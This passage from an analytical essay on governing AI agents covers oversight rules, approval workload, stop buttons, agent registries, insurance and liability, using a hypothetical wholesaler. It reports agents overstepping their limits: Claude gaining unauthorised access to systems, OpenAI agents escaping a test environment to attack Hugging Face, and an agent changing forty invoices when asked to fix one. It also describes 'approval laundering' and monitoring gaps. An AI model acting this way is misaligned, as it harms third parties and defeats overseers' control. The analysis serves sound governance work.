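The laws on oversight would have added little. The EU's rules were not in force, and the test was not among the uses they list. If the tip had led to an innocent person's arrest and that person had sued in California, AB 316 would have prevented Anthropic from arguing that Claude acted autonomously. The claimant's best evidence of negligence would have been the gap in the instructions, because a company that sends a model to random web pages can foresee that it will find forms there.

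Criminal law does not apply well to this case. Pennsylvania punishes anyone who pretends to give the police information about an offence while knowing that they have none, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that any person knew about the tip when Claude sent it. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Its definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have covered a tip that was treated as spam.

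The amount of material to check helps explain the delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious cases, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did) found three incidents. In August, Anthropic located transcripts that this search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

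Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 85 years to do the review. Human overseers at that scale depend on software to select what they see, so a selection error can hide an incident from all of them.

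### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes. But research suggested that people are bad at this, because they accept wrong recommendations, reject right ones, and may add their own biases.

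If so, an oversight rule lets an agency use a faulty system but doesn't protect the people the system affects. A welfare office can answer criticism of its fraud-detection software by saying that a caseworker makes the final decision, even if that caseworker has 90 seconds per file. When the decision is wrong, the office and its supplier can blame the caseworker, who becomes a moral crumple zone. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

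Recent evidence supports part of this argument. In He and colleagues' study, people reviewed two-thirds of a software company's changes, but most of those reviews left no comment. The company could truthfully have told a customer how many changes were reviewed without mentioning the lack of comments. Article 26 carries a similar risk because a deployer could train its overseers well and then give them more cases than anyone could read. A regulator might reply that the "support" a deployer must provide includes enough time, but the article does not specify this.

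However, much of the research Green drew on concerned people using risk scores that they could not quickly check. A programmer can test whether an agent's code works. Oversight is likely to be more effective where the overseer can check a result independently, and less effective in hiring or welfare, where a mistaken rejection may never be discovered.

Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that a named overseer gives victims and regulators someone to question. A rejected applicant learns little from a company's statement that its "system" made the decision. Victims and regulators can ask a named person how long they spent on the case, what the screen showed and whether they could have changed the result. In Philadelphia, the police could question Anthropic, but a named supervisor of the test could have explained who wrote the instructions and who was supposed to read the logs.

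This reply justifies naming an overseer as a witness more than as the person to blame, because an overseer who expects blame has a reason to say as little as possible. Naming an overseer therefore helps most if the company stays liable whatever the overseer did.

Green's proposal and the reply are compatible. A regulator could require a hiring company to name its overseers and to show, before it starts using an agent, how many planted errors they catch at their normal workload. If they catch 12 out of 100, the regulator should not let the company present their approval as a safeguard, but naming them would still give applicants someone to ask.

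## Applying the maritime steps to a company's AI agents

Suppose a wholesaler runs 200 AI agents that order stock, answer customers, correct invoices and change delivery dates. Its AI policy names one employee, Sato, as their overseer. State A would require much more than a named overseer before it let the example ship sail.

### From a name to a stop button

The agents work around the clock, but Sato works 40 of the week's 168 hours. Covering the whole week takes at least five people, including Sato. One person is on duty at a time and accepts the watch in a log, as a master accepts command. Their salaries are the main cost of this step. According to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, companies that use its identity system must already name a human sponsor for every agent, who is accountable for the agent's access and for how long it stays in use. But a sponsor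 may be asleep when the agent acts, so without a watch log the wholesaler will be unable to say who was in charge at 03:00 on Sunday.

The wholesaler has no equivalent of STCW to follow for overseers' qualifications. It could write a short course and then test people by planting bad requests among ordinary ones, at the speed of a normal shift. This would take perhaps a week per person, plus the time to invent convincing errors. Without training, overseers will approve commands they can't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on their files. A better screen would help with more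 of those prompts than training would.

The written envelope would list each agent's tasks, accounts and spending limit. Ramasamy calls such a document an "Action Authority Envelope" in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and adds that any agent created by another agent must inherit it. Otherwise an agent with a £500 limit could create ten helpers with £500 each. Someone has to revise the envelope whenever the business changes, and a tight one will block some useful work. A missing envelope is hard to spot from permissions alone. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do without exceeding any permission. An agent told to correct one invoice might change forty because it had access to them all.

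Most agents can stop more safely than a ship in a traffic lane. But if an agent stops after paying a supplier and before recording the payment, the wholesaler may pay twice. In its fallback state, the agent should finish or reverse the current transaction and then wait. Programmers have to build this for each kind of task, and duplicate payments after an outage are a sign that they haven't.

The override should cancel an agent's passwords and network access from outside the agent, because a typed instruction to stop is only more text for the model to interpret. It also has to cut off the agent's copies and helpers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), investigators later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, so stopping one would have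 achieved little.

Many companies could not stop just one agent. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If 90 of the wholesaler's agents share a key, Sato must stop all 90 or none, and may hesitate for too long. Separate keys take work to manage. The wholesaler can quickly check whether it has them by running a drill in which Sato tries to stop one agent.

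### 3.6 seconds for each approval

If each agent asks for five approvals an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds, every hour brings:

200 × 5 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 500 minutes of checking

That would keep more than eight people constantly busy, but Sato works alone and has 3.6 seconds for each request. Sato could properly check the requests of 24 agents at most, and a sensible limit would be lower because requests arrive in bunches. With 16 agents, Sato would spend 40 minutes of each hour checking. At that ratio, the wholesaler would need 13 overseers on every shift, which might cost more than the agents save.

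A company could ignore the problem for months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. Approval times would reveal it, because a person can't read a thousand requests an hour.

Thirty seconds may not be enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the request. One agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder, and another might ask to send the folder to a supplier. Each request looks harmless by itself, but together they would give the supplier the customer list.

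People also get worse at refusing dangerous commands as they review more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent and the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a volume Sato would reach in three minutes.

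Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Sato therefore adds very little as a second reader of every command. The comparison may favor the check, because Anthropic sells the product that contains it and the testers were not protecting their own systems. But an overseer who caught five times as many commands as the testers would still have caught only 68%.

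The wholesaler can give Sato a more useful job. The table is based on three assumptions: a tenth of actions are hard to undo, an agent's plan for an eight-hour day takes two minutes to read, and narrower permissions remove four-fifths of requests.

| Arrangement | Items for a person each hour | Minutes of checking | What Sato can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,000 | 500 | Reporting that the job is impossible |
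| Approve only actions that are hard to undo | 100 | 50 | Each of those decisions |
| Approve each agent's plan for the day | 25 | 50 | Obvious faults in a plan, but not an agent's departure from it |
| Sample a tenth of actions afterwards | 100 | 50 | Reading the sample carefully and reporting patterns |
| Narrow the permissions | 200 | 100 | The remaining decisions, if a second person shares them |
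| Narrow the permissions, then approve only what is hard to undo | 20 | 10 | Each decision, with up to three minutes for it |

Asking for approval less often can be safer as well as cheaper. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who has already approved 300 routine actions is likely to approve a malicious one too, so the safest number of requests is below the maximum. The wholesaler must then decide which actions are easy to undo. If it treats cancelling an order as easy to undo and the customer has already bought elsewhere, the wholesaler is responsible for the mistake, not Sato.

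People seem to pay more attention to an agent's plans than to its single commands. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may be matters of taste, so the higher rate doesn't prove that people catch more dangers by reviewing plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among the alternatives to approving each action, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent mid-task.

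Sampling is good at finding errors that recur. A one-off error has a 10% chance of appearing in Sato's sample, while an error that an agent makes 22 times has a 90% chance of appearing at least once. But sampling happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop a payment to a fraudster.

Narrower permissions are the best place to start because they work even when Sato is tired, but they need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls confining an agent to an isolated environment safe but "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. The wholesaler should also write firm prohibitions instead of rules that send every doubtful case back to Sato. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own standing rules blocked less overreach than people who approved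 actions one by one. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under those rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked.

### Records and money

Like a remote operations centre, the wholesaler should log what the screen displayed and which other requests were waiting. It should also log when Sato opened each request and what the agent then did, because the action taken can differ from the one approved, which researchers call "approval laundering". Storing these records costs little, but timing every decision is intrusive, and the wholesaler should not use the timings to make Sato work faster.

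Sato cannot pay for a large loss, so the wholesaler needs either enough money of its own or insurance. It may wrongly believe that it is insured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most cover for agents comes from older policies that never mention AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Specialist policies pay up to $50 million, which is plenty for a wholesaler, but they are expensive and often narrow. The cheapest precaution is to ask the insurer in writing whether an agent's mistake is covered. Otherwise, the wholesaler may discover an exclusion only when it makes a claim.

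### Where agents differ from ships

None of these steps requires the wholesaler to have a flag State. A firm can limit Sato's workload or cancel a password without anyone's permission. The comparison with ships is weaker when outsiders need to find the responsible party and make it pay.

Unlike a ship, an AI agent can be copied quickly. The wholesaler could have 2,000 agents within hours, built on one company's model, running on servers in a second country and dealing with customers in a third. Their software might change the same day a surveyor inspects it. The operator of the example ship had minutes to respond, while an agent can send 400 emails before Sato has read the first.

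*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a homeowner who asks an agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents, and one of the agents breaks into a defence contractor's network. When the police arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to owning the one that authorised the connection. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another. A ship's name and registration papers provide both kinds of identity.

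A related difficulty is that AI agents have no flag State. The law of the sea has relied on the master as the identifiable person through whom a flag State exercises its jurisdiction (Opinio Juris, 2026). No country has a comparable duty to control an AI agent, or an equivalent of the master through whom to exercise that control.

Maritime law also lets claimants sue and arrest the ship itself when its owner is absent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could treat an ownerless agent similarly by seizing its funds or "arresting" its software. Seizing funds could work. Arresting software is much less promising because a seized copy of an agent, unlike a ship, is worth nothing to a creditor, and another copy may still be running.

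These difficulties are worst for agents with no known owner. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), sorts agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. Existing liability rules all fail for the third group because there is nobody to hold liable. The wholesaler's agent has a known developer, and the wholesaler is the deployer, so a customer harmed by the agent has someone to sue.

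### Identifiers, registers and compulsory insurance

Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and lorries. Agents would need registration, identification, verification, financial backing, traceable records and a way to suspend them.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a possible identification system in which a registry would record the person or company behind each agent and issue an identifier. As with a number plate, the public could learn little about the owner from it. A business could ignore the identifier for a small purchase, but ask for proof of authority before accepting a large payment. After an incident, the registry could disclose the owner through a legal process. The system would also have to track copies and mergers of agents, and work whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield and colleagues think it could start without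 legislation, but concede that a central register might expose private information.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents. If someone stole one of the wholesaler's identifiers, the register would point to the wrong company, so Sato's override should cancel the identifier too.

Official registers are still narrow. The EU's register of high-risk systems records a system and its provider, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so a customer could not use it to find out which firm's agent had cancelled an order. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, a bill announced in July by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would create a federal register of trusted agents. The bill concerns agents that serve consumers, so it would probably not cover those in a wholesaler's back office. Kevin Werbach's proposal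 goes further. As *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises it, a basic tier would give an agent an identifier, and full registration would add a bond from which victims could be paid.

Someone has to enforce registration. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, which lawful businesses may refuse to serve. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, would begin enforcement with the firms that sell computing power, since no agent can run without it. They admit that agents could turn to private hardware or stolen credentials, and that the rule would mostly bind those already inclined to obey. Broughel replies that this is true of most regulation, including the rules that make banks identify their customers, and that a rule should be judged by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. This is a fair answer for fraud, but it is less reassuring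 if a single unregistered agent can do enormous damage.

Arbel and colleagues go as far as proposing an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners, and the corporation could lose its own assets in a lawsuit. Hadfield and colleagues report that lawmakers in Argentina and Delaware are considering bills for similar entities, but note that firms could use them to shift liability onto an agent. The wholesaler might put its 200 agents into such a company, leave only £1,000 in its account and tell the restaurant to sue that company instead of the wholesaler. A register of owners helps little unless the law also requires the company to hold capital or insurance.

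Compulsory insurance would compensate victims more reliably than it would prevent accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers have the most potential to reduce harm where the risks are catastrophic, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discipline firms over small ones. Trout therefore prefers a narrow mandate, requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, to a broad and shallow one. Trout works for a company that develops standards for insuring AI, but the article also gives critics' examples of insurers underpricing risks to win business or rewarding box-ticking. Wholesalers would need only a modest compulsory policy, like a driver's, whose purpose would be to pay claims.

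Agency law, the law on people who act for others, offers a way to assign liability without a register. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to guide when those who design, deploy and supervise agents should be liable, and suggests a higher standard of care for agents built for a specialised field. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl object in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) that the more independence the law attributes to software, the harder companies will try to limit their own liability for it. They are right about the incentive, but a court can apply agency law's rules on employers to a company without treating its software as an employee.

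### The overseer, the deploying firm or the developer

The wholesaler's agent that cancelled a restaurant's standing order, and closed it for a weekend, is a useful test of where responsibility should fall.

Sato may have been the only person able to stop the cancellation. Sato also knows the customers, and would recognise that a restaurant does not usually cancel its food order on a Friday. If overseers face no consequences, some will approve everything. These are good reasons to discipline Sato if Sato had three minutes, a clear warning and a working stop button. They do not justify discipline if Sato had only 3.6 seconds per request, because punishment would change only who holds the job. In either case, Sato cannot compensate the restaurant for its lost weekend of business.

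The wholesaler decided how many agents to run, what they could do and how many people to employ, and it keeps the savings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the wholesaler's position with that of an employer, whose liability depends on control over how the work is done. Software cannot agree to be anyone's legal agent, but a court is likely to treat it as the instrument of the firm that configured it and gave it credentials. The restaurant already knows who the wholesaler is and has a contract with it. However, a small firm cannot inspect the model it rents and may go bankrupt after a large loss.

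The developer can correct a fault for every customer at once. If a model update made agents read "pause my order" as "cancel my order", thousands of wholesalers might have the same problem that weekend, and few would lose enough to justify a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so such a fault could spread widely. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of advanced AI while other people bear most of the risk. An essay in Noema proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced systems, like that for people who keep wild animals or use dynamite, with punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

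That comparison suits a model that could help cause a disaster better than it suits a cancelled vegetable order. The developer did not decide to let the agent cancel orders without asking, and could not have known that Sato had 200 agents to watch. Geistfeld also warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability would make businesses insure against injuries that victims' own policies already cover, and that customers would pay for both through higher prices.

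For ordinary losses, the deploying firm should pay first, because it has the most control and the victim can find it. It should then be able to recover from the developer if the model was defective. The law needs to protect this right, because a developer can write a contract that excludes it. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to leave failures of the underlying model out of their policies for now. Without legal protection, the wholesaler could therefore have neither insurance nor a claim against the developer for the one kind of error it could not prevent.
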